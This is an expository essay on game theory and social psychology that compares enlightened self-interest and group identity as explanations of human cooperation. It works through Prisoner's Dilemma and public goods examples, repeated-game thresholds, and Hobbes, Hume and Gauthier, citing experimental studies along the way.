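# Enlightened self-interest and group identity as explanations of human cooperation

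## The games, the classical prediction and the two explanations

People often give something up to help a group. They vote, join strikes, keep promises to near-strangers and clear ditches that water other people's fields as well as their own. The two leading explanations are enlightened self-interest and group identity. According to the first, people cooperate because they expect to benefit later or indirectly. According to the second, they cooperate because they see themselves as members of a group, which changes what they value or how they reason about what to do.

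A farmer who spends a Saturday clearing her village's shared irrigation channel may expect her neighbours to help in return when her roof needs mending. Or she may think of the channel as "ours" and of clearing it as a job that "we" have to do. Her behaviour is the same either way, and we can tell the two motives apart only when circumstances change. If she is working to earn her neighbours' goodwill, we would expect her to stay at home when nobody will ever know who did the work. If she is acting as a member of the village, secrecy should matter much less, and whether she sees the people downstream as part of her group should matter a good deal.

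Researchers try to create such circumstances in the laboratory with simple games for money, where they control who meets whom, who learns what, and how much each choice pays.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version. Each player chooses to cooperate or to "defect" (not cooperate) without knowing the other's choice. In the table below, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

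| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns you 1 more whatever the other player does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice.

The other player faces the same payoffs, so two players who each want the most for themselves both defect and get 1 each. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. A player who switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player cooperates, because that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection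 is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is also the only outcome that both players would exchange for another, since each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever they choose.

The dilemma does not depend on these particular payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, use the standard labels: T (temptation) for a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for a lone cooperator. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. They also require that 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total. The payoffs here meet that condition, since 2R is 4 and T + S is 3.

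### A public goods game

A public goods game is a social dilemma for several players, who contribute to a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Take four players with 20 tokens each, and let the experimenter multiply the pot by 1.6. A token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, and each of the four players receives a quarter of that, or 0.4. If player *i* contributes *x*ᵢ tokens, that player's payoff is

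πᵢ = 20 − *x*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄).

If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and pays each player 24. The contributors end with 24, while the free rider, who also kept the original 20, ends with 44.

A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, and a token contributed returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. The giver loses this amount whatever the others contribute, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general condition that the return to the giver from one token must be below 1, while that return times the number of players must be above 1. The experiments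 in that paper included groups of 100 with a return of 0.3, where each contributed token creates 30 for the group but the giver still loses 0.7.

### What the prediction of no cooperation assumes

The classical prediction is that nobody cooperates in either game. It depends on three assumptions: players care only about their own payoff, they play the game once, and they understand it and reason correctly.

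In *Analyzing Collective Action*, Elinor Ostrom (2009), a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, explains that almost all formal models assume that everyone knows the payoffs, that everyone chooses independently and simultaneously, and that no outside authority enforces agreements. Under these conditions, the models unambiguously predict zero cooperation in a single round.

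Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) stress in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation* that game theory assumes players act rationally *given* their preferences, and leaves open whether those preferences concern only their own money. Selfishness is an additional assumption. A player who valued the other's money as highly as her own would look at the total in each cell of the table. If the other cooperated, the total would be 4 if she cooperated and 3 if she defected. If the other defected, it would be 3 if she cooperated and 2 if she defected. She would therefore cooperate in both cases, as game theory would predict. Her preferences would not form a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the money payoffs still would.

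Game theory also covers repeated games. If two selfish players expect to meet again and neither knows which meeting will be the last, one can adopt a grim trigger strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. Against such a partner, a player who defects gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating can be the better choice if the continuation probability (the chance, after each round, that another follows) is high enough. But the theory then permits too many outcomes. Ostrom describes an explosion in the number of equilibria, which range from no cooperation to full cooperation.

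If the players know which round is last, the original problem returns. In that round they have no future to protect, so selfish players defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before it either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Unlike dominance in a single game, this argument requires each player to trust the other's reasoning. Ostrom cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that if some players might not be fully rational in this sense, the fully rational ones may also cooperate in the early rounds.

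Game theory can therefore predict cooperation. It rules it out only when selfish, clear-headed players play a game once, or are in the last round of a game whose end they know. Two people who never deal with each other again may still be watched by others who will deal with them later. A generous choice in front of colleagues can benefit the person who makes it, so experimenters who want a true one-shot game also make the choices anonymous.

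Enlightened self-interest drops the assumption that the game is played once. The player is still selfish and still reasons well, but has more at stake than the payoffs in the table. Group identity, in its simplest form, drops the assumption that players care only for their own payoff. Another form leaves the payoffs unchanged but changes what counts as correct reasoning, so that the player asks what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. Some people may also contribute because they have misunderstood the game, which would support neither explanation.

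### How much people cooperate

Gächter and colleagues provide the cleanest figures for one-shot games. They recruited 1,609 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had each play a single Prisoner's Dilemma chosen at random from eight. Cooperation ranged from 47 to 64 percent depending on the payoffs. University students, who played all eight games and learned no results until the end, cooperated less, at 28 to 49 percent. A quarter of the students defected in every game, as classically predicted, while 8 percent always cooperated and the remaining two thirds cooperated in only some games.

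Before choosing, these participants had to answer eight questions correctly about how each combination of choices would affect both players' earnings. This rules out the most basic misunderstandings of the payoffs, though it does not prove that participants saw the dominance argument. The stakes were small, about three dollars per person on average for those who played one game, but the researchers point to earlier experiments in which higher stakes seemed to change little.

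The variation in cooperation across the eight games is as hard to explain on the classical view as the overall level. Defection is the dominant choice for a selfish player in all eight, so the exact payoffs should make no difference. Yet people cooperated more when the payoff for mutual cooperation was much higher than for mutual defection. The highest cooperation rate, 64 percent, came in a game where the payoff was 500 for mutual cooperation and 200 for mutual defection, even though a player who cooperated alone received only 20.

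Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, found a different pattern when she pooled 96 studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma with more than 3,500 participants. Risk, meaning how much a cooperator loses if the other player defects, best explained the differences between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her 73 games played once or with changing partners. When they kept only the 36 that met both of their conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of risk shrank and could no longer be distinguished from zero. Halving a sample makes effects harder to detect, so this result alone would not be conclusive, but they also found no effect of risk in their own experiments.

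Both explanations can account for the response to mutual gains. Players may respond to them because they think about the pair. But larger mutual gains also make cooperation easier to sustain in repeated dealings, so a person who brings habits from ordinary life into the laboratory could respond to them for that reason. Both explanations also fit the evidence on expectations. In the experiments where people played all eight games, those who thought the other player likely to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. This belief shouldn't affect a selfish player when defection earns more whatever the other player does. It could affect someone used to returning favours, or someone willing to do their part in a joint effort as long as others do theirs.

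Older results on the Prisoner's Dilemma vary far more. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies found average cooperation of 47.4 percent, but individual results ranged from 5 to 96.9 percent, so the average is of little use for predicting cooperation in any particular game. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022) reports a slight rise in cooperation among strangers in experiments conducted between 1956 and 2017 with more than 63,000 American participants.

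The usual benchmark for public goods games is a meta-analysis by Jennifer Zelmer. According to the review *Aging and wisdom*, it covered 27 studies with 711 groups and found that players contributed an average of 37.7 percent of what they had, or about seven and a half of the 20 tokens in the running example. Some groups stayed together for a whole session, so the figure mixes one-shot play with play in which players could benefit from a reputation.

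Contributions also fall as people play more rounds. The fall is especially informative when each round is a separate one-shot game, because participants then have no relationship to build or lose. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* presents data from an experiment with 27 such games in a row. The average contribution started at 6.53 tokens, dropped to 1.64 by the ninth game and reached 1.07 in the last. The median was zero from the third game on, but 21 percent of participants still gave something in the last game, so the average describes almost nobody.

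Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. Cooperators may stop giving because they are disappointed when others don't match them. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared explanations across 237 public goods games and favoured the view that many people misunderstand the game at first and learn from their earnings. On that view, some early giving reflects confusion rather than a willingness to pay to benefit the group.

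Players give more when they get more back, up to a point. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* describes one-shot public goods games that differed in how much of each token came back to the giver. Average contributions rose steeply as the return went from about 0.37 to 0.55, and levelled off at around 63 percent of the maximum above 0.7. A selfish player who understood the game would give nothing at any return below 1.

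All this is strong evidence that at least one of the three assumptions is false for a large share of people. It cannot show which one, and different assumptions may well be false for different people.

### Telling the explanations apart from their neighbours

Enlightened self-interest covers two main ways that helping others can bring help in return. In direct reciprocity, you help someone because that person may help you later. In indirect reciprocity, you help someone because third parties who learn of it may help you. In both cases, cooperators expect to gain overall and should stop cooperating once they no longer expect to.

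The group identity explanation starts from the psychological concept of social identity, which the Noba Project's textbook chapter *Cooperation* defines as the extent to which a person identifies as a member of a particular social group. For this to explain cooperation, membership must change the person's aims or reasoning. In one version, members give weight to each other's payoffs. In another, called team reasoning, they look for the combination of actions that is best for the group and do their part in it. Much of the support for team reasoning comes from the Hi-Lo game, in which two players get 2 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they choose differently.

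Group identity differs from altruism towards anyone. A general altruist would pay 1 to give any stranger 2, whereas someone moved by group identity would care whether the stranger was "one of us". Concern for a person can even work against the group. The Noba chapter describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants could put resources into a common pool that grew by 50 percent, give them to one particular member, or keep them. Participants whom the experimenters had encouraged to imagine the feelings of a member in distress were more likely to give to that member instead of the pool, which left the group as a whole worse off.

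People may also cooperate to follow a norm, keeping a promise or taking turns because it is the right thing to do, with no thought of a return and no special feeling for the group. In research by Norbert Kerr and colleagues, which the same chapter describes, groups talked for five minutes before a public goods game. Members who had committed themselves to cooperating tended to keep their word even when their choices were anonymous. Fear of being found out cannot explain this, but conscience or group identity can. By Ostrom's account, Kerr and a co-author also concluded that talking gives a group a sense of solidarity. Because conversation produces promises and fellow feeling at the same time, it is hard to separate their effects in an experiment that merely allows people to talk.

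Raub and colleagues have a more basic objection to norms as an explanation. Saying that people cooperate because they have absorbed a norm of cooperation leaves unexplained where the norm came from and what sustains it. They add that the same person may obey a norm at one time and break it at another, which a fixed habit of obedience does not explain. The objection also applies to group identity if "she identified with the group" just means that she cooperated. To explain cooperation, identification has to be something a researcher can measure or change independently of it.

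### Macy on identity and interest

In *Identity, Interest and Emergent Rationality* (1997), the sociologist Michael Macy presents the two explanations as rival research traditions on group solidarity. Researchers in the identity tradition treat solidarity as people affirming the categories to which they belong. Those in the interest tradition look for the incentives that would lead rational egoists to act together.

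Macy found both explanations inadequate. Identity theorists explain why similar people stick together, but they overlook how much members stand to gain from what the group provides. Interest theorists explain why people who depend on one another cooperate, but they have trouble explaining enthusiastic self-sacrifice and moral righteousness. They can account for a striker who hopes for higher wages, but are puzzled by one who gladly gives up far more than any wage rise could repay.

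He proposed resolving this by tracing each tradition to a strategy in the evolution of cooperation. Interest corresponds to reciprocal altruism, the exchange of favours over time, and identity to kin altruism, sacrifice for relatives. He explained the mechanism the following year in *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* (Macy 1998). On this account, evolution acts on rules of behaviour, which may be genetic or cultural. A rule can spread because it brings its carrier a later return, or because it leads its carrier to help others who follow the same rule, even at a net loss to the carrier. Shared dress or language can mark people as likely to follow the same cultural rule, much as kinship does for genetic rules.

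Macy's synthesis neatly unifies the two explanations, but it addresses origins and does not settle the dispute about motives. A soldier who dies for his regiment gains nothing from the success of the rule he followed. If he died because he saw himself as one of the regiment, group identity still explains his motive, however the capacity for it arose. Macy was clear that a rule's "interest" does not imply a purpose in anyone's mind.

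He also described generalized reciprocity, in which a person helps members of her own group because she expects others in the group to return the favour later. This behaviour fits both traditions, since identity theorists would expect her to favour insiders and interest theorists would expect her to want a return. If an experiment shows that people are kinder to their own group than to outsiders, researchers therefore cannot tell which explanation is right unless they also control what participants expect to get back.

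## The theory of enlightened self-interest

### Hobbes, Hume and Tocqueville

The claim that selfish people have good reason to help each other is much older than game theory. Thomas Hobbes defended it in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, against an imaginary opponent he called the Foole. The Foole sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. If the other party has already done his share, the Foole has nothing more to gain by doing his own.

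Hobbes replied that nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. A man who breaks his agreements shows that he thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him, so he can find allies only among those who misjudge him. He may be lucky and find some, but he could not have counted on it, so breaking his agreements was still unreasonable. Hobbes said the same of a rebel who seizes a throne, and added that the rebel's success teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

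The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) presents the Foole's challenge as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises. If Claudia keeps hers, Laura does best to break her own. Even if Claudia is honest, she will not keep her promise if she suspects that Laura thinks like the Foole, and both end up worse off than if both had kept their promises.

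Hobbes's reply works well against a cheat who is likely to be caught, but less well against one who has good reason to think that nobody will find out. Philosophers also disagree about how to reconstruct the argument. *Hobbes’ Reply to the fool* criticises the versions by Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, but agrees with Hobbes that keeping agreements is rational.

David Hume gave the problem its best-known illustration in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on both days, but neither cares about the other or trusts him to return help out of gratitude, so they work alone and both lose their harvests.

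Hume thought people could not be cured of selfishness but could learn to satisfy it indirectly. A farmer can help a neighbour he doesn't care about because he foresees that the neighbour will return the service to keep up the exchange "with me or with others", a phrase that covers both direct and indirect reciprocity. Hume describes a promise as a form of words by which a person accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks it.

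Hume did not think that all help was self-interested. He thought that friends do things for each other without thought of advantage, and that people invented promises to distinguish self-interested dealings from these favors. He also thought that once the practice of keeping promises exists, a moral sentiment comes to support it. A person today might therefore keep her word out of conscience, even if people first kept promises out of self-interest.

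A century later, Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that Americans explained almost everything they did by enlightened self-interest, or "interest rightly understood", including the time and money they gave to help each other and the state. He thought this doctrine was useful but limited, because it encouraged small daily acts of self-denial but no great sacrifices. He also thought that Americans sometimes acted on generous impulses, as people do everywhere, but seldom admitted it. If he was right, we cannot settle why people cooperate by asking them, because they may give whatever reason their society finds respectable.

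### When cooperation pays in a repeated game

Hume's penalty of never being trusted again works like a grim trigger strategy, in which a single defection ends cooperation for good. Suppose two people repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and let *w* be the continuation probability. If your partner plays grim trigger and you always cooperate, your expected total is

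2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*).

If you defect now, you get 3 once and then 1 in every later round, because neither of you will cooperate again. Your expected total is

3 + *w* + *w*² + … = 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting now if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2. Planning to defect later doesn't help, because you would then face the same choice.

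Raub and colleagues give the general condition, *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P stand for temptation, reward and punishment. Here the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. If the reward for mutual cooperation were 2.5, the threshold would fall to 1/4.

A continuation probability of 1/2 is not very demanding. The players can then expect one more round on average, which is enough to offset a defector's gain in the current round. The threat is also credible, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best response to a partner who always defects is to defect as well.

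The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In the four-player public goods game, a lone free rider gets 44, compared with 32 if everyone contributes and 20 if nobody does. If one lapse makes everyone stop contributing for good, the threshold is (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or 1/2 again. With 100 players and a return of 0.3 per token, it drops to about 0.02, because a free rider saves little and stands to lose the contributions of 99 other people.

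In theory, then, large groups should cooperate very easily. But in a group of 100, the other 99 people would have to notice one person's lapse and end a profitable arrangement over it, which is hard to believe. The theory assumes that every player has reliable information about what every other player did, and Raub and colleagues warn that this is often doubtful in large groups.

Even two players can misread each other. A farmer who finds the irrigation channel blocked may not know whether her neighbour neglected it or a storm undid his work. If she never reacts, a selfish neighbour will neglect the channel every time. If she stops cooperating for good, they may both lose years of useful help over an accident. In the models of this problem that Raub and colleagues discuss, she does best to withdraw her cooperation from time to time and then resume it.

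### Tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This strategy won a tournament of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes its success to two properties that Axelrod identified. It is "nice", because the player starts out willing to cooperate with anyone, and "provocable", because the player stops cooperating with someone who takes advantage.

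With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat has the same threshold as grim trigger. Against a tit-for-tat player, you could defect in every round or alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 3 and 0 in turn. Neither does better than steady cooperation if *w* is at least 1/2.

The threat to retaliate is less credible, however. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one of them defects once. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator can expect 3/(1 − *w*²). If she forgives the defection, they return to mutual cooperation and she can expect 2/(1 − *w*). At a continuation probability of *w* = 0.9, retaliating is worth about 15.8 and forgiving is worth 20. A selfish player would therefore rather forgive, and a partner who knows this has less reason to fear retaliation.

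It is also somewhat unclear what cooperation's success in Axelrod's work proves. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) attributed it to the limited set of strategies that Axelrod allowed in his best-known simulation. This limit gave the game many cooperative equilibria and none of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which did not change the equilibria in this way, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

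### The folk theorem

Repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not inevitable. The table below gives the expected total payoffs for two players who each choose between grim trigger and always defecting when the continuation probability is 0.9.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| **You always defect** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

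A player who expects the other to use grim trigger should use it too, and a player who expects the other to defect in every round should do the same, so both pairs of strategies are equilibria. The players now face a coordination problem more than a dilemma. Their situation is similar to the Hi-Lo game, where one equilibrium is better for both but each player's best choice depends on what the other will do.

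There are many more equilibria than these two. According to the folk theorem, if the continuation probability is high enough, players can sustain any feasible pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than mutual defection would. For example, Anna might defect in every third round while Ben cooperates throughout. Anna then averages 2⅓ per round and Ben 1⅓. Ben accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which would give him only 1 per round.

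A theory that permits full cooperation, no cooperation and regular exploitation predicts very little. Game theorists often narrow the possibilities by assuming that players won't settle on an equilibrium if another would be better for all of them. This rules out permanent defection but still allows both equal cooperation and the arrangement that favours Anna, since she would lose by switching to equal cooperation. It is also unclear how a selfish player acting alone can count on others to pick the better equilibrium.

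Raub and colleagues describe a more modest way to get predictions, which is to assume that cooperation becomes more likely as the condition for it becomes easier to meet. People should then cooperate more when the continuation probability is higher and less when the temptation to defect is greater. This extra assumption is sensible and makes the theory testable, but a failed prediction could mean that either the theory or the assumption is wrong.

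### A known last round

If players know which round is the last, none of these cooperative equilibria survive, because the reason to defect in that round then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that real players in such games commonly cooperate at least some of the time and earn more than the theory predicts. They show that a small doubt about the other player can explain this even if players are rational and self-interested.

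In their main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. Call the first player Clara and the second Robert, and suppose Robert is in fact selfish and free to do as he likes. If he ever departs from tit-for-tat, he reveals that he isn't limited to it, and from then on both players defect. If he keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Clara has reason to go on cooperating. With many rounds left, he has far more to gain from continued cooperation than from one successful defection. Clara may suspect that he is only imitating tit-for-tat, but she keeps cooperating because she benefits too.

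Kreps and colleagues calculated how many rounds must remain for imitation to be certainly worthwhile. With the payoffs used here, the number is 8/*q* + 2, where *q* is the probability Clara gives to Robert being a tit-for-tat player. If she thinks the chance is one in ten, Robert will certainly imitate tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. These bounds are cautious, and they give an example in which the players should defect only in the last round. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has a limit that does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round.

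Cooperation can survive even if Clara knows that Robert is selfish, as long as Robert is not sure that she knows. He then acts as if he were unselfish in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because that is better for her too. Cooperation breaks down when his selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both know he is selfish, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

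In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperating until near the end is then an equilibrium, but so is defecting throughout, and the players cooperate only if each expects the other to. If everyone knows that one player is selfish, neither cooperates, even if the other might not be selfish.

Both models assume that the calculating player is selfish, but that player must at least suspect that other kinds of people exist. People who identify with their group could be among them. The two explanations may therefore support each other, since a few sincere cooperators could give selfish people a reason to cooperate too until the game is nearly over. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in the laboratory and judged that it predicted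 behaviour well.

### Reputation among strangers

Most people also cooperate with others they will never meet again. This can be worthwhile for a selfish person if her future partners hear about it.

Suppose that helping someone costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the person helped. People meet a new partner each time, and each helps the other unless he or she knows that the other does not help. Let *q* now stand for the chance that a partner knows your reputation. If you always help, you receive *b* and pay *c* in each meeting, which leaves *b* − *c*. If you never help, you pay nothing and receive *b* only from partners who don't know about you, which comes to (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better if

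*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*.

The chance that a partner knows your reputation must be greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is a game of this kind, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so the threshold is 1/2. A repeated game with one partner has the same threshold because, in any game of this form, T − R is the cost of helping and T − P is the benefit, which makes the trigger condition cost over benefit as well. In the repeated game, the threshold applies to the continuation probability, which is the chance that the same person will be there to respond. Here it applies to *q*, the chance that the next person will know how to respond.

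The calculation assumes that reputations are accurate. It also assumes that onlookers can distinguish someone who refuses to help a known cheat from someone who never helps at all, though both have refused. And someone has to take the trouble to pass on true information. Raub and colleagues discuss institutions that help people share this information, such as eBay's feedback system and the Maghribis, a coalition of medieval traders. They add that such institutions also need explaining, because a selfish person has little reason to spend time writing honest reviews to help strangers.

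### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Even in a game that is played only once and unobserved, a selfish person might want to be someone who cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers must decide whether to stay at their mortars or flee. The payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one flees, he escapes and the other dies. Promising to stay would not help much, since each would still have the same reason to flee. They need something to hold them at their posts, whether a literal chain or a figurative one.

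Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, argued that a rational person can forge such a chain in her own character. He was answering Hobbes's Foole, and his argument has six steps:

1. A rational person tries to satisfy her own preferences as fully as possible.
2. She could be a "straightforward maximizer", who always chooses the act that is best for her. Or she could be a "constrained maximizer", who gives up that advantage for the sake of a fair and mutually beneficial result when she expects others to do the same.
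3. There are enough constrained maximizers about, and people can recognise each other's dispositions reasonably well.
4. Constrained maximizers therefore do better, because they cooperate with each other and exclude straightforward maximizers.
5. It is therefore rational to become a constrained maximizer.
6. If it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even in a single game where defecting would pay more.

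MacIntosh points out in *Two Gauthiers?* how ambitious this is, because Gauthier thought he had justified voluntary obedience to moral principles from instrumental rationality alone, the rational pursuit of one's own ends.

Many critics object to the third step, because people's dispositions are not transparent. Gauthier needed them only to be partly visible, and we can work out how visible from a simple version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for another constrained one with probability *m*, and then cooperates and gets nothing. On average, constrained maximizers get 1 + 0.5*p* − 0.5*m*, and straightforward maximizers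 get 1 + *m*. Constrained maximizers therefore do better only if *p* is more than three times *m*. If they make up only a tenth of the population, *p* must be more than eleven times *m*.

This may be realistic in a village but is much less so among strangers, and straightforward maximizers have good reason to fake the right signals. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by allowing constrained maximizers to exploit each other by accident. He also suggested that Gauthier's argument works for one rational person who joins a population of people who simply follow rules, but not if everyone else is also choosing a disposition strategically.

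The sixth step also has a problem, because a disposition to act irrationally can be useful. A person who would carry out a ruinous threat may never have to, because nobody will dare to provoke her. But if someone does, carrying out the threat still ruins her. Similarly, a reputation for constraint may have brought Laura a partner, but once Claudia has kept her promise, Laura gains by breaking her own. Gauthier can reply that if Laura were able to think like this, she would not really have the disposition, and Claudia might have seen that. This explains why Laura can't easily both attract a partner and gain by breaking her promise, but it doesn't show that keeping her promise is now the best thing for her to do. By 2013 Gauthier had abandoned this account of why rational agents cooperate.

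His argument could fail as a justification and still describe how some people behave. A constrained maximizer would cooperate in a one-shot game if she thought the other player would probably cooperate too. Gächter and colleagues found this link between beliefs and choices. Someone who identifies with a group might make the same choice for the same reason, but a constrained maximizer cares about group membership only as a clue to how others will behave.

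### What the theory predicts

If enlightened self-interest explains cooperation, people should cooperate more when they expect to meet again, and when others who may deal with them later are watching. They should cooperate less when they could gain more by defecting, and stop in a last round that nobody else will hear about. Being in the same group should matter only if it changes what people expect to get back. It may well do so. According to the hypothesis of bounded generalized reciprocity, people favour their own group because they expect its members to help one another and to hear about who has helped.

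Some of these predictions separate the explanations better than others. People who identify with a group may also care about their own future, so a rise in cooperation when the future matters more shows that self-interest plays a part but does not exclude group identity. The anonymous one-shot game is a harder test of self-interest. There is no other round and no later partner will know what the player did, so helping is a loss if it costs the player anything. Yet many people cooperated in the one-shot games run by Gächter and colleagues.

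One defence of the theory is that people bring their habits into the laboratory. Most dealings in ordinary life are repeated, so people learn rules that suit repeated games and wrongly apply them to a game played once. Raub and colleagues attribute this view to the economist Ken Binmore, among others. Binmore expects selfish play only if the game is easy to understand, the incentives are adequate, and people have enough time to learn by trial and error.

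The habit explanation fits the fall in contributions as people play more one-shot public goods games. It also fits Gächter and colleagues' finding that larger mutual gains raised cooperation, while the risk of cooperating alone had no clear effect. Under grim trigger, the threshold for cooperation falls as mutual cooperation becomes more rewarding compared with mutual defection, and it does not depend on what a lone cooperator gets. But this match is only suggestive, since a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate should care about the risk of cooperating alone even in a repeated game.

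Habits can explain cooperation under either theory. People also grow up in families, teams and villages, where they may get used to asking what is good for everyone. If they carry that habit into the laboratory, their cooperation supports group identity. To favour self-interest, Binmore's defence needs independent evidence of which habit people bring, for instance that those whose daily dealings are more often repeated or observed cooperate more with strangers.

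Another defence is that people doubt whether the encounter is really the last. Participants may not quite believe an experimenter's promise of anonymity, and in ordinary life nobody can be certain of never meeting a stranger again. Even a small doubt can be enough to justify cooperating, because being too trusting once does less harm than spoiling a long partnership by mistake. Suppose that defecting gains a person 1 today but, if there turns out to be a relationship, loses them 1 in each of the next 20 rounds. Cooperating is then the better bet if the chance of such a relationship is more than 5 percent.

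This is close to Hobbes's warning that a cheat cannot count on other people's errors. It can also be tested. If participants cooperate because they doubt the experimenter's promise of anonymity, making that promise more convincing should reduce cooperation, and the participants who believe it most should cooperate least. If they cooperate out of habit, a more convincing promise may make little difference at first, and cooperation should fall only as they gain experience of games that really have no later consequences.

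## The theory of group identity

Group identity might lead a person to cooperate even in an anonymous one-shot game, either because she values other group members' payoffs or because she asks what "we" should do. The two accounts often predict the same choice, but their predictions differ in some very simple games.

### Caring about other members

The first account relies on payoff transformation, which replaces a player's own payoff with a weighted mix of her own and others' payoffs. Let *w* now be the weight she gives the other player's payoff and 1 − *w* the weight she gives her own. A selfish player has *w* = 0, and a player who counts both payoffs equally has *w* = 1/2.

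Suppose a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives weight *w* to the other player's payoff and 1 − *w* to her own. If the other player cooperates, she values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3(1 − *w*). If he defects, she values cooperating at 3*w* and defecting at 1. Cooperating is better in both cases, and so is her dominant choice, if *w* is greater than 1/3. This means she only has to care slightly more than half as much about his payoff as about her own.

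In larger groups, the threshold depends on whether she applies *w* to the other members' total payoff or to their average. In the four-player public goods game, a contributed token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three 1.2 in total, or 0.4 each. The threshold is again 1/3 if she uses the total, but 0.6 if she uses the average. With 100 players and a return of 0.3 per token to each player, the two thresholds are about 0.02 and 0.7. Saying that she cares about the group could therefore mean that she contributes readily or hardly ever.

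If *w* comes from group identity, it depends on who the other player is. A woman whose *w* is 0.4 for people from her village and 0.1 for everyone else would cooperate with the villagers and defect against outsiders. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, describe related research on "social value orientation", which is whether a person mainly wants to maximize her own payoff, the joint payoff, the other's payoff or her lead over the other. Most researchers now measure it by questionnaire as a lasting trait, and people with a cooperative orientation cooperate more in social dilemmas. A trait that someone brings to every game is not group identity, but Messick and McClintock, who introduced social value orientation in 1968, treated it as something an experimenter could change, for example by calling the other player a "partner" instead of an "opponent".

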